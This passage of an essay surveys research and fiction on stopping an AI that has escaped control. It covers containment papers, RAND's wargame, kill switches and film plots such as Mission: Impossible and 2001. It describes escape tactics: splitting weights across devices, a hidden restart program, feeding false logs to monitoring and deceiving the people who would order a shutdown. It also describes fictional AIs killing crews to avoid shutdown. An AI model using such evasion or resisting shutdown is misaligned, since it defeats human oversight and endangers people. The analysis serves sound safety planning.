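In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the two peer reviewers of Vermeer's paper, agrees that a hunter would probably need to be as unrestricted as the rogue AI, but thinks it would be too slow as a first response. He proposes first cutting off what the AI needs to survive, such as data centres, networks and power, and then using hunters to remove what is left.

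Removing the last copies could be very hard. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices before people contain it. It leaves behind a program that watches the news and other communications for signs that people are relaxing their emergency measures, then restarts the AI across the same devices. The AI would run very slowly and would have needed access to a great many devices beforehand, but it would know why its first attempt had failed.

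His surest remedy is to leave some of the emergency measures in place indefinitely, or to replace the networks and computers. He doubts that people would do either unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. They would be strongly tempted to reconnect everything, especially if the AI had been silent for months.

Hunters would be harder to use late, because they travel over networks that people would have shut down by then. Technicians could carry a hunter from machine to machine, but a technician at a computer can usually wipe the machine and install a clean copy, as Hugging Face did, which makes the hunter unnecessary. A hunter would be more useful on a partly restored network, where people could reach machines remotely while blocking most of the AI's traffic.

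Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about preparations made before any AI escapes. His examples include robots that stop working unless a system under human control regularly renews their authorisation, and power stations that people can shut down by hand. The AI couldn't get around these just by being clever. He would also prepare food supplies and other essentials for a long shutdown, because leaders will be more willing to order one if they know people can survive it.

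Another RAND paper is optimistic that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence. A forum reply, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, points out that such defences would also protect people from a company or government that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power, whereas containing the AI in its developer's laboratory would not.

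Barnett is more pessimistic about stopping an AI once it has spread. He thinks even Vermeer's pulses and internet shutdown might fail, for example because some data centres have shielding. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it. Governments could plausibly watch the large sites where companies train models, but a stolen copy could run in far more places. Nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare now to restrict the training of catastrophically dangerous models.

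### Cutting the power to one building

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that US authorities could not both quickly and legally cut the power to a rogue AI in a known building, though this seems much easier than anything Vermeer studied. The paper places a power cut at the end of a series of measures, any of which might fail.

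| Measure | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | Its developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, and a court order takes time |
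| Force others to cut its network connections | Network companies and exchange points | They miss one connection, or the legal powers prove inadequate |
| Cut off grid electricity | The power company or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Their example is an agent that a medium-sized company has adapted from another developer's model and runs on rented computers. It breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and power companies, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the agent.

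Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous AI, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. In this case, officials would probably have to go to court. Even a successful order to disconnect the building from the grid might achieve little, because data centres in two recent incidents kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

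A more capable AI could also cause several of these failures itself, by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or interfering with the computers that would carry it out. If it could move to other machines faster than people could detect it and order a shutdown, cutting the power probably wouldn't stop it.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which people rehearsed the decisions that officials would face. Vermeer was one of the paper's four authors, and RAND published it in October 2025, a month before his own paper.

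The 50 participants included 17 current or former government officials, some of whom had held very senior posts. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Groups of 11 to 14 played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each run lasted two hours and had two parts.

In the first part, a huge cyberattack has hit robots, drones, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and they have not communicated or revealed any motive.

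The players had the most difficulty deciding whom to blame. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could ruin the response.

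Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

In the second part, every group wanted to attack the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked RAND's imaginary government for many things it didn't have, including:

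- a way to counterattack
- experts who could quickly capture and study a copy of the AI
- shutdown switches for particular machines, so that officials wouldn't have to turn off everything
- backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care
- a private channel to the Chinese government for discussing rogue AI.

One group also pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems, so officials would need another way to communicate. In two groups, players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots, while others feared civilians would also wreck machines the country needed.

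Role-play can reveal problems that planners have overlooked, such as the conflict between the possible responses to China. It is much worse at showing whether a countermeasure would work. The AI in this exercise followed a script, so no decision by the players could have stopped it from spreading. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but they were reacting to a scenario in which RAND had already decided that the AI had spread across the world's computers.

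The Hugging Face attack supports the exercise's point about blame. Tracing the agents to their owner took days, even though the owner was an American company that wanted to cooperate.

### Government and company plans in 2026

The United States has had a national plan for serious cyberattacks since 2016. Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that a draft update from December 2024 grades incidents from "white" to "black". A black incident is an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. The attack in RAND's exercise would surely qualify. But this is a general plan for coordinating government agencies, and it doesn't supply the counterattack RAND's players wanted.

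Planning for rogue AI in particular became more visible after the Hugging Face attack. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while members of Congress criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". In October, the US national standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) notes that the practices are voluntary.

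Two weeks later, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House had left CISA out of its new AI task force. Experts thought this could make it harder for the task force to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. RAND's players needed those companies' help to shut down particular machines.

Companies have been building their own emergency controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants to make the shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. These controls work on agents that a company runs or whose access it manages, but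 they would do little about a copy running on a stolen computer.

A proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, could reach further. AI chips would stop working without a valid licence, so an escaped AI would lose its computing power when the licence ran out. Much of the technology exists, but manufacturers would have to make it far harder to defeat and build it into the chips before the AI escaped. The think tank suggests that countries coordinate to put it in every advanced chip, but older chips would keep working without a licence.

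All these plans also depend on someone noticing the AI in time. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. For example, Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and reliably caught only eight.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on defence planning, recommends preparing dedicated teams and resources before an AI escapes. It also points out that companies train AIs on public discussions of how to detect and counter them. A rogue AI could therefore know Vermeer's options in detail before anyone tried them. This may be a good reason for governments to keep some countermeasures secret, but secrecy also makes it harder for outside experts to find mistakes in a plan that nobody can safely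 rehearse against a real opponent.

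## How stories depict the contest

The writer of a story decides whether a countermeasure works, so a human victory in fiction is not evidence that people could win. But for the victory to make sense, the writer has to give the machine a weakness. Four weaknesses are common. The machine may exist in only one copy, have a flaw it never repairs, be unaware of what people are planning, or be willing to talk, which gives people a chance to change its mind.

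### How often people win

The nearest thing to a formal count of endings is an informal table of 157 films by the science fiction author Jason Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*. People avert the threat in 81 films, the AI wins outright in 20, and it causes no catastrophe in the other 56. Excluding those 56, people win about 80% of the time.

One person chose and classified these films, and the article's numbers are inconsistent. It mentions a dataset of 61 films in one place, and it puts outright AI victories at one in nine when the table gives about one in eight. Many of the machines are killer robots or dolls that are no smarter than their victims. Boyd lists ways of beating them, such as blowing up the building or uploading a virus, but doesn't count how often each works.

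Other studies have counted different things. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a model to classify more than 24,000 film summaries and found that AI characters have been villains about half the time for seventy years. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, grouped 113 films by the part AI plays in them, such as a helper or an oppressive system. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) used a language model to label 13,058 moments from 783 works and found that the most common reason for a fictional machine's bad decision was that it had misinterpreted its instructions (14.8%).

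In films, people probably beat a dangerous AI more often than not. Only well-known examples, not a count, support the narrower claim that a person often beats a far more capable AI with a virus, a trap or a paradox.

It is also debatable how many of the machines are far more capable than the humans. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), a survey of 120 films and television shows, suggests that film and television may never have shown a proper superintelligence, because the human characters keep outthinking the machines.

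### *Mission: Impossible* and the Entity

The Entity, the AI in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), began as an American cyber weapon. Its makers tested it by having it sabotage the *Sevastopol*, a new Russian submarine. Instead, it tricked the crew into sinking their own vessel with a torpedo and then escaped onto the internet.

The Entity can enter almost any network, forge any message and predict what people will do. In Venice, it imitates a colleague's voice to send the hero, Ethan Hunt (Tom Cruise), the wrong way. Its human helpers at first include a killer named Gabriel. Most governments want to control it, and Hunt is almost alone in wanting to destroy it.

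In the second film, the Entity takes over the world's nuclear weapons, one country at a time. By the time the American president has to decide whether to strike first, it controls eight of the nine arsenals, according to GamesRadar+. Officials think they could destroy the Entity, but only by destroying the internet with it.

Luther Stickell, the hacker on Hunt's team, writes a piece of malware called the Poison Pill in a laboratory under London that has no network connection. The pill can't stop the Entity by itself. The plan also requires:

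- the Podkova, a module containing the Entity's original source code, which Hunt has to recover from the wreck of the *Sevastopol*
- access to a vault of computers in South Africa, where the Entity intends to survive the nuclear war it is about to start
- an optical drive that Luther has built in secret to hold the Entity
- someone to unplug the drive at exactly the right moment.

Gabriel, whom the Entity has abandoned, steals the pill and leaves Luther to die with a bomb. Hunt chases him in a biplane, climbs onto Gabriel's plane in flight and takes the pill back. He connects it to the Podkova while falling with his parachute on fire. This fools the Entity into entering Luther's drive instead of the vault's main computer. Grace, a pickpocket who has joined the team, pulls out the drive within 100 milliseconds, just before the missiles launch.

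The Entity is still intact at the end, and Grace gives Hunt the drive that holds it. The plan is a form of containment, despite the talk of poison. It is closest to the honeypot on Bostrom's list, since people offer something the AI is seeking and wait for the AI to take it.

### What the plan assumes about the Entity

The plan's best feature is that it uses the Entity's need for a shelter. A nuclear war would destroy most of the computers the Entity runs on, and people control the shelter's door. A countermeasure can exploit this kind of bottleneck, but the Entity created the need itself by deciding to start the war.

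The old source code is harder to believe. In *Mission Impossible*, a commentary on the first film, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "obvious nonsense" that people could use an early version of a self-rewriting AI's code to control or kill it. He hoped somebody in the sequel would try the code and find that it did nothing.

A reader replied that the old code might still matter because an AI has a reason to keep its goals when it rewrites itself. Suppose an AI wants to collect paperclips unless someone emails it a photo of a juggling octopus. It wouldn't hand over control to a successor that wanted something else, so every later version should stop when it sees the photo. Another reader objected that the AI might not value this exception and could drop it during an upgrade. A third thought the exception might survive if the designers had built the AI so that they could prove the exception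 would persist.

The reader's argument works better for goals than for flaws. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to give its successor the same goal, but no reason to preserve a bug that lets its enemies trap it. Luther's pill seems to depend on something like a bug. An early copy of the Entity could still be useful for practice, as KataGo's attackers found, but the Entity has had years to change since the submarine sank.

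An even larger assumption is that no other copy of the Entity exists when Grace pulls out the drive. A program usually moves between computers by copying itself and then deleting the original. The Entity is spread so widely that officials fear they can't remove it without destroying the internet, so it would have to delete itself from all those machines before entering the vault. It has no reason to do this, because even if it expects the missiles to destroy the other copies, it could leave them running until the missiles land.

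The Entity also has to enter the trap without suspecting anything, although in the first film it seems to know what everyone will do next. The films explain this by having Hunt's team keep its secrets away from computers. The Conversation describes the heroes of *Dead Reckoning* falling back on paper archives, analogue communications and personal friendships. This is sensible, and governments might keep some countermeasures secret for much the same reason. But Gabriel has held the pill, and the Entity knows enough about Luther to tell Hunt that he will die. The story works only if the Entity never learns about the drive or wonders why its enemies are letting it into the vault.

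The timing is also a problem. A sprinter who moves within 100 milliseconds of the starting gun is charged with a false start, because officials assume that nobody can react so quickly. Grace would have to guess the moment in advance. The Entity would also have to enter the drive within those 100 milliseconds. If it were only as large as today's biggest freely available models, about a terabyte, it would have to transfer at 10 terabytes per second.

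The film presents this plan as unlikely to work, and SlashFilm quotes its odds as "one in a trillion". The Wider Angle suggests that Hunt may not have won at all, because he forms his strategy after the Entity shows him a vision of nuclear war, and the Entity may have wanted him to choose it. Mowshowitz suspected something similar in the first film. The only reading that made sense to him was that the key to the source code was useless and the Entity was using Hunt for some other purpose. If either reading is right, the Entity's apparent stupidity is part of its plan, but nothing on screen confirms this.

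### Beating the machine with a virus

*Independence Day* (1996) has probably the best-known computer virus in film, though the enemy is an alien fleet and not an AI. Force fields protect the aliens' ships from every human weapon, so David Levinson, a satellite engineer, writes a virus to switch the fields off. He and a fighter pilot fly a captured alien craft into the mothership and upload the virus, which spreads to the other ships. Human pilots can then shoot those ships down, and the two men destroy the mothership with a nuclear bomb.

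The aliens are vulnerable because all their defences depend on one ship. They also don't know the plan, and they admit a craft that has been missing since it crashed in the 1940s. The least believable part is that a human laptop can communicate with an alien computer at all. But Levinson's virus has to do less than Luther's pill, because it only has to remove the force fields long enough for ordinary weapons to work.

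The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) depicts the contest more carefully. Harold Finch has built an AI called the Machine, which watches the population through cameras and telephones and predicts violent crimes. A rival AI, Samaritan, also tries to reshape society. SlashFilm compares both with the Entity because they foresee what people will do and act through human agents.

In the last episodes, Finch has a virus called Ice-9 that can destroy Samaritan. It would also destroy the Machine and do great damage to the world's computers, so he hesitates for a long time before releasing it. The virus spreads, but Samaritan has kept a backup and sends a copy of itself to a satellite. Finch's side sends a copy of the Machine after it, and the Machine wins. John Reese, Finch's closest ally, dies protecting the transmission.

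In *Person of Interest*, Samaritan makes copies of itself, which avoids the biggest mistake of the *Mission: Impossible* films. The virus destroys all but one copy, which survives in a known place where another AI, the Machine, can fight it. That is close to Gruetzemacher's advice to first cut off what a rogue AI needs and then send hunters after what remains. Earlier in the final season, the Machine keeps losing simulated fights against Samaritan, but the writers still have it win the real one. They also make it loyal to Finch's side, which Yudkowsky and Soares would consider the hardest part.

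In some stories, the designers have left a way to stop the machine. Verdict describes the ending of *T.I.M.* (2023), in which a woman halts a murderous household robot by saying a safe phrase. The phrase is a fixed flaw, much like the web address that stopped WannaCry, and it works because somebody put it there beforehand and the robot hasn't removed it.

### Beating the machine by talking to it

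Captain Kirk of the original *Star Trek* series (1966–1969) defeats several computers in conversation. In "The Changeling", a space probe called Nomad destroys anything imperfect, but it spares Kirk because it has mistaken him for the man who created it. Kirk points out the mistake, and Nomad follows its own rule and destroys itself. In "The Ultimate Computer", the computer M-5 takes control of Kirk's starship and kills people on other ships during a war game. Kirk gets it to agree that murder deserves death, and it shuts itself down.

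"I, Mudd" uses a real paradox. Kirk tells an android named Norman that everything Harry Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd then tells Norman, "I am lying." If Mudd's statement is true, it is false, and if it is false, it seems to be true. Norman can't resolve the contradiction and stops working, which disables the other androids he coordinates.

All three machines are willing to talk and have a fixed flaw, which is that they can't set a contradiction aside. There is little reason to expect a real AI to have this flaw. Programmers often set a time limit on a calculation that might never end, and a computer stuck on one task can usually get on with its others. People also notice contradictions in their own beliefs and keep thinking. The theorems about undecidable problems don't support Kirk's tactic either, since they don't imply that a machine will break if someone asks it about one.

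In *WarGames* (1983), the computer learns something through conversation. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased games, breaks into WOPR, a military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles. He gets in through a back door left by its designer and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR keeps playing after he disconnects and begins to search for the real launch codes. The officers can't unplug it, because the missile silos would launch if they lost contact, on the assumption that their headquarters had been destroyed.

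Lightman gets WOPR to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and every game ends in a draw. WOPR then simulates one nuclear war after another, finds that nobody wins any of them, and gives up. It says that "the only winning move is not to play" and offers a game of chess.

WOPR's weakness is again its willingness to talk, but instead of tricking it, Lightman gets it to discover that it can't win a nuclear war. This changes its behaviour because it wants to win. The same lesson wouldn't stop an AI that could get what it wanted from a nuclear war. The Entity, for instance, expects to survive one.

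### Switching the machine off

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. After HAL reports a fault that doesn't seem to exist, two astronauts shut themselves in a pod where it can't hear them and discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills one of them, Frank Poole, while he is working outside the ship, and then kills the three crew members in hibernation.

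The other astronaut, Dave Bowman, has gone out in a pod to recover Poole's body, and HAL refuses to let him back in. Bowman has left his helmet behind, but he manually opens an emergency airlock and blasts himself through the vacuum into the ship. He then climbs into the room that holds HAL's memory and removes the memory piece by piece while HAL begs him to stop.

In *2001*, HAL knows about the plan to disconnect it. It still loses because its only copy on the ship is in a room that a person can enter, and because it can't block a hatch that works by hand. This makes the story much more believable than most stories of human victory, since people don't need to outthink HAL once they can reach its hardware. But because the crew gave away their intentions, four of the five are dead before Bowman gets there.

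Films have kept using the same weakness long after computers became networked. In *Tron: Ares* (2025), as Scraps from the Loft summarizes it, the heroes break into the Dillinger company's mainframe and shut it down, which stops its programs from taking physical form again. Boyd says such endings rest on the comforting fantasy that the system is somewhere people can find it, when real systems often have duplicates and backups.

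### *Colossus*, where the sabotage fails

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain with its own power supply so that no enemy can interfere with it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile. The governments give in, but too late to stop one missile from reaching its target.

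The scientists try two countermeasures. In the first, programmers try to overload Colossus with work, but it notices and has them shot. In the second, technicians secretly disable the warheads one at a time during routine maintenance. This is clever because Colossus rules by threatening to use the missiles, and without them it would be powerless however intelligent it was. But Colossus knows about the sabotage and waits, then detonates two of the missiles in their silos, killing the men working on them.

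Sci-fi Interfaces lists Colossus among the fictional AIs with weaknesses that people can exploit, but in the film, nobody manages it. Colossus has only one body, in a known place, which was enough to doom HAL, but its makers protected it so well from sabotage that they can't sabotage it themselves. It also watches Forbin day and night. He persuades it to allow him some privacy with a colleague, Cleo Markham, by pretending that they are lovers. They use the time to exchange plans, but Colossus still discovers the sabotage.

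At the end, Colossus announces that it will abolish war and that people will come to love it. Forbin says they never will. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) groups the film with *I, Robot* and Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", whose machines also protect people from harm by taking away their freedom. The film is based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones. In his 1974 sequel, *The Fall of Colossus*, people defeat the computer, but they need help from Mars.

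### *Terminator 3*, where there is nothing to blow up

In the earlier *Terminator* films, people have reason to hope they can prevent a nuclear war started by Skynet, a military AI. AISafety.info points out that Skynet fights back because people try to switch it off, a response that makes sense for an AI with almost any goal.

In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the countermeasure fails. A computer virus is spreading through the world's networks and disrupting the armed forces. Under pressure from his superiors, General Robert Brewster activates Skynet to hunt the virus down. But Skynet created the virus, and activating Skynet gives it control of the military. The film shows the danger of releasing a hunter-killer AI that people can't control, although here the hunter and the rogue are the same AI.

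In *Terminator 3*, John Connor and Kate Brewster take explosives to a mountain base where they expect to find Skynet's central computer, but they find only an old fallout shelter. Skynet is software running on ordinary computers all over the world, so there is no single machine for them to destroy. The Terminator sent to protect them knew this and let them go there so that they would survive the war. The missiles launch while they are in the shelter.

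The writers have removed the usual weakness, and people have no other plan. But a nuclear war should also harm Skynet, because it would destroy many of the computers Skynet runs on and the power stations that supply them. The Entity, by contrast, looks for a shelter first.

### *Ex Machina*, where the keeper opens the door

*Ex Machina* (2014) is about containment before an escape. Nathan, who owns a huge internet company, keeps a robot called Ava in a sealed part of his remote house. He invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to judge whether she is conscious. Ava can cause power cuts that disable the cameras, and she uses them to warn Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb comes to believe she cares about him and learns that Nathan plans to erase her memory.

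Nathan has expected this. He explains that the real test was whether Ava could get Caleb to help her escape, and that he chose Caleb because Caleb would be easy to influence. He has also used a battery-powered camera to overhear Caleb's plan to reprogram the doors that night so they open during a power cut. But Caleb suspected that Nathan was listening and had already reprogrammed them the night before. Ava gets out, kills Nathan with the help of another robot, and leaves Caleb locked inside.

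In *Ex Machina*, Ava can escape without being far more intelligent than Nathan because she only has to persuade Caleb, a lonely man who can change the locks. The AI player in Yudkowsky's AI-box games likewise has to persuade one person. The locks work as Caleb programmed them. Nathan is right about Ava's method but still loses, partly because he relied on his surveillance to learn when the danger would come. He has also sent his staff away and kept the project secret, so nobody else is there to stop her.

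### Vinge's Countermeasure

Vernor Vinge, the novelist who found that he couldn't write about a mind greater than his own, came closest to a way around the problem in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). In the novel, how well anything can think depends on where it is in the galaxy. Near the centre, even human-level intelligence is impossible. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and machines can't become superintelligent. The Beyond, further out, allows faster travel and better machines. The Transcend lies past that and is home to superintelligences called Powers.

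Human researchers at the edge of the Transcend open an archive billions of years old and wake a hostile Power, later known as the Blight. It kills or takes over almost everyone there, then spreads through the Beyond, where it controls whole civilisations and destroys another Power, Old One. One ship escapes to a planet near the bottom of the Beyond, carrying the Countermeasure, which also comes from the archive. The people on board didn't design it and don't understand how it works.

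The Blight knows that the ship is dangerous and sends a fleet after it. Pham Nuwen, the man who activates the Countermeasure, can do so only because Old One left part of its knowledge in his mind before it died. The Countermeasure then pushes the Slow Zone outward over a vast region of space. The Blight can't function in the Slow Zone, so it dies wherever the zone reaches it.

The Blight is vulnerable because it needs a particular kind of physics to think and can't repair or replace it, not because of secrecy or a programming mistake. The people in the novel are brave and very lucky, but one superior mind had to make the weapon and another had to show Pham how to use it. Their victory also does far more harm than victories in most stories. The expanded Slow Zone cuts many innocent civilisations off from technology they depend on and strands countless ships between the stars, and Pham dies.

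## Why writers let the human win

In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, people find a weapon against the Blight that a more capable mind made for them, rather than devising one themselves. Most writers instead let a person win with a clever idea. There are several possible explanations, and more than one may be true, but they predict different things about the stories.

| Possible reason | What it predicts |
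|---|---|
| Audiences enjoy a fight that either side could win | Long, close contests and hardly any sudden defeats |
| Authors can't think of a cleverer mind's plans | Machines with plans a person could have made, or plans that stay hidden |
| The hero has to cause the ending | A countermeasure that one person can invent, carry or say aloud |
| Writers reuse endings that worked before | The same few weaknesses in every period, whatever real computers are like |

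### A fight either side could win

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct, with no warning and no other civilization replacing it. He thought this might be much more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch".

*Not Built to Think About AI*, a chapter of the ebook *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that a quick human victory would be just as dull. *The Lord of the Rings* would have sold fewer copies if Frodo had dropped the ring into the volcano from the back of a giant eagle. The chapter also quotes Keefe Roedersheimer, a programmer who told an NPR reporter that a real superintelligence would be much worse than *Terminator*. When the reporter asked what could be worse than people hiding in burnt-out buildings while machines shot at them with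 lasers, Roedersheimer answered, "All the people are dead."

A writer who wants a close fight has to hold the machine back. In the Terminator films, Skynet sends walking robots that throw people into walls when they could break their necks. Releasing a lethal virus would be quicker, but it would end the story too early.

This explains why the fight is long better than it explains why the human wins, since a close fight could go either way. Money is probably part of the reason the human wins, because sequels are harder to make if the hero and everyone else have died.

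### Plans the author can't think of

Around 1962, in his last year of high school, Vernor Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!", the first story he sold. It is about Norman, a chimpanzee with a direct link to a computer that holds the American government's files. Vinge had meant to write about a man, but his younger sister told him that everything except the chimpanzee sounded dull. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls planning to move on to "the important story, the one with a human hero".

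John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought Vinge's chimpanzee story but turned down the one about a superintelligent human. "Sorry—you can't write this story," he replied. "Neither can anyone else." The anecdote comes from Vinge's own account in his collected stories. The short-story writer Ted Chiang repeats it in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, an essay on early fiction about superintelligence. Chiang says Vinge submitted the second story, while the Lifeboat Foundation says he only proposed it.

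Vinge could give Norman more knowledge than any person has, because a reference book can supply that, but he couldn't give him better judgement than he had himself. Norman can recall every secret door code and the complete instructions for flying a light aircraft, but he is overwhelmed by irrelevant facts, and he stalls the plane soon after take-off.

Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's view silly. Campbell had spent years publishing stories about space travel before NASA existed and about atomic bombs before 1945. One of them, Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline" (1944), described a uranium bomb accurately enough that military intelligence investigated.

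But Cartmill could get his bomb from published physics. A writer who wants to describe a superintelligence's winning plan has to find the plan first, which is the same difficulty the novice has with Deep Blue. Unlike a chess player, though, a writer also controls the opponent. In *Dead Reckoning*, the Entity can foresee everything Hunt does without the writers knowing how it could, because they decide what Hunt does. So fiction can show what a superior mind achieves but has trouble explaining how it does it.

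Many authors have avoided the problem by killing the superior mind early. In J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), generally considered the first novel about superhuman intelligence, the boy genius Victor Stott ignores a warning that ordinary people may turn to brute force, and he dies before he has done much. Chiang sees the same solution in two later stories, whose superhuman characters die or degenerate before they can carry out their plans to conquer humanity. The hero of Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) survives longer. John learns to fight after meeting a bully and makes himself rich so that nobody can control him, but he and his fellow superhumans eventually choose to die rather than fight the whole world.

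The stronger side loses in these stories because no author can write what it would do next, not because a human outwits it. Chiang allows that the stories could instead be read as warnings about hubris, which writers have been issuing since the *Epic of Gilgamesh*.

Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* is about the point beyond which he thought people could no longer predict the future. In it, he admits that science fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots. He told Strange Horizons about two that he used himself. One is an enormous disaster that sets technology back. The other is the system of zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which let him decide how clever anything could be in each part of the galaxy.

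### The hero and the microbe

In the *Poetics*, Aristotle criticized plots that a god resolves from outside, and modern writers get much the same advice. Emma Coats, a former Pixar artist, wrote in a well-known list of storytelling rules that writers may use coincidence to get characters into trouble, but using it to get them out is cheating.

H. G. Wells broke this rule in *The War of the Worlds* (1898). His Martians defeat every army sent against them and then die, through no human plan, of ordinary bacteria to which they have no resistance. *Independence Day* reused the ending about a century later but replaced the bacteria with a computer virus written by one of its heroes, so a human gets the credit. He gets the idea when his father tells him to get up off the floor before he catches a cold.

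Some of the other weaknesses are much older than computers. In Jewish legend, a rabbi brings a clay man, the golem, to life by writing *emet* ("truth") on its forehead, and stops it by rubbing out the first letter to leave *met* ("dead"). The safe phrase in *T.I.M.* is the same device. The Sphinx destroys herself when Oedipus answers her riddle, much as computers do when Captain Kirk confronts them with a contradiction. These resemblances don't prove that anyone copied, because a fixed flaw is a convenient way to end a story and writers could easily keep inventing it. The borrowing is obvious in *Independence Day*, though, because of the joke about the cold.

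Real countermeasures usually look nothing like the ones in fiction. The routine security work that got OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face would be hard to turn into a good film. Marcus Hutchins came much closer to a film plot when he stopped WannaCry on his own, but he did it by accident, and a screenwriter would have to make him do it on purpose.

### When the machine wins

Boyd informally counted 101 films in which an AI threatens a catastrophe, and the AI wins outright in 20 of them. So storytelling doesn't require writers to let people win, and any explanation of why they often do can be tested against these 20 films.

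Campbell's objection holds up well even in stories where the machines win, because none of the writers had to think of anything beyond human ability. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot" and ends with the robots having killed almost everyone. They win because the factory has made so many of them and governments have used them as soldiers, which any audience can follow. Colossus wins with missiles and cameras, and Ava by making a lonely man want to rescue her. In *Terminator 3*, Skynet's plan stays hidden until it has worked.

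The three films also keep the outcome in doubt until near the end, which fits the idea that audiences want a close fight. They only partly follow the rule about heroes. Caleb causes the ending of *Ex Machina* by reprogramming the doors, so a hero's choice can matter even when it leads to disaster. But almost nothing John Connor and Kate Brewster do in *Terminator 3* affects whether the war happens.

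The reuse of old endings could explain a human defeat as easily as a human victory, so it doesn't explain why writers often choose victory. The servant who turns on its master is at least as old a pattern as the monster with one weak spot.

The best-supported explanation is that stories need a close fight and authors struggle to portray a mind far more capable than their own. For both reasons, the machine behaves in ways a person could beat, which makes a human victory easy to write. But this judgement rests on a handful of famous examples. A proper test would choose stories without regard to their endings, then record details such as whether the story ever shows the machine's plan.

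### Evidence without probabilities

The effect of these endings on people's judgement matters more than writers' reasons for choosing them. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first reply was about *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Read the Sequences), he argues that even the most careful science fiction is not an analysis of the future, because a story can't present events as probabilities. He parodies a story that tries, giving its hero a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Even if a character is ignorant, the author can't write "I don't know" and has to choose one weapon.

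The details that make a story vivid also make it less likely to come true. The trap in *The Final Reckoning* needs the pill, the old source code, the vault, the drive and perfect timing. If each had an independent 50% chance of working, all five would work about 3% of the time. *Not Built to Think About AI* cites research showing that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of many will. They may therefore underestimate an opponent that has many possible ways to succeed.

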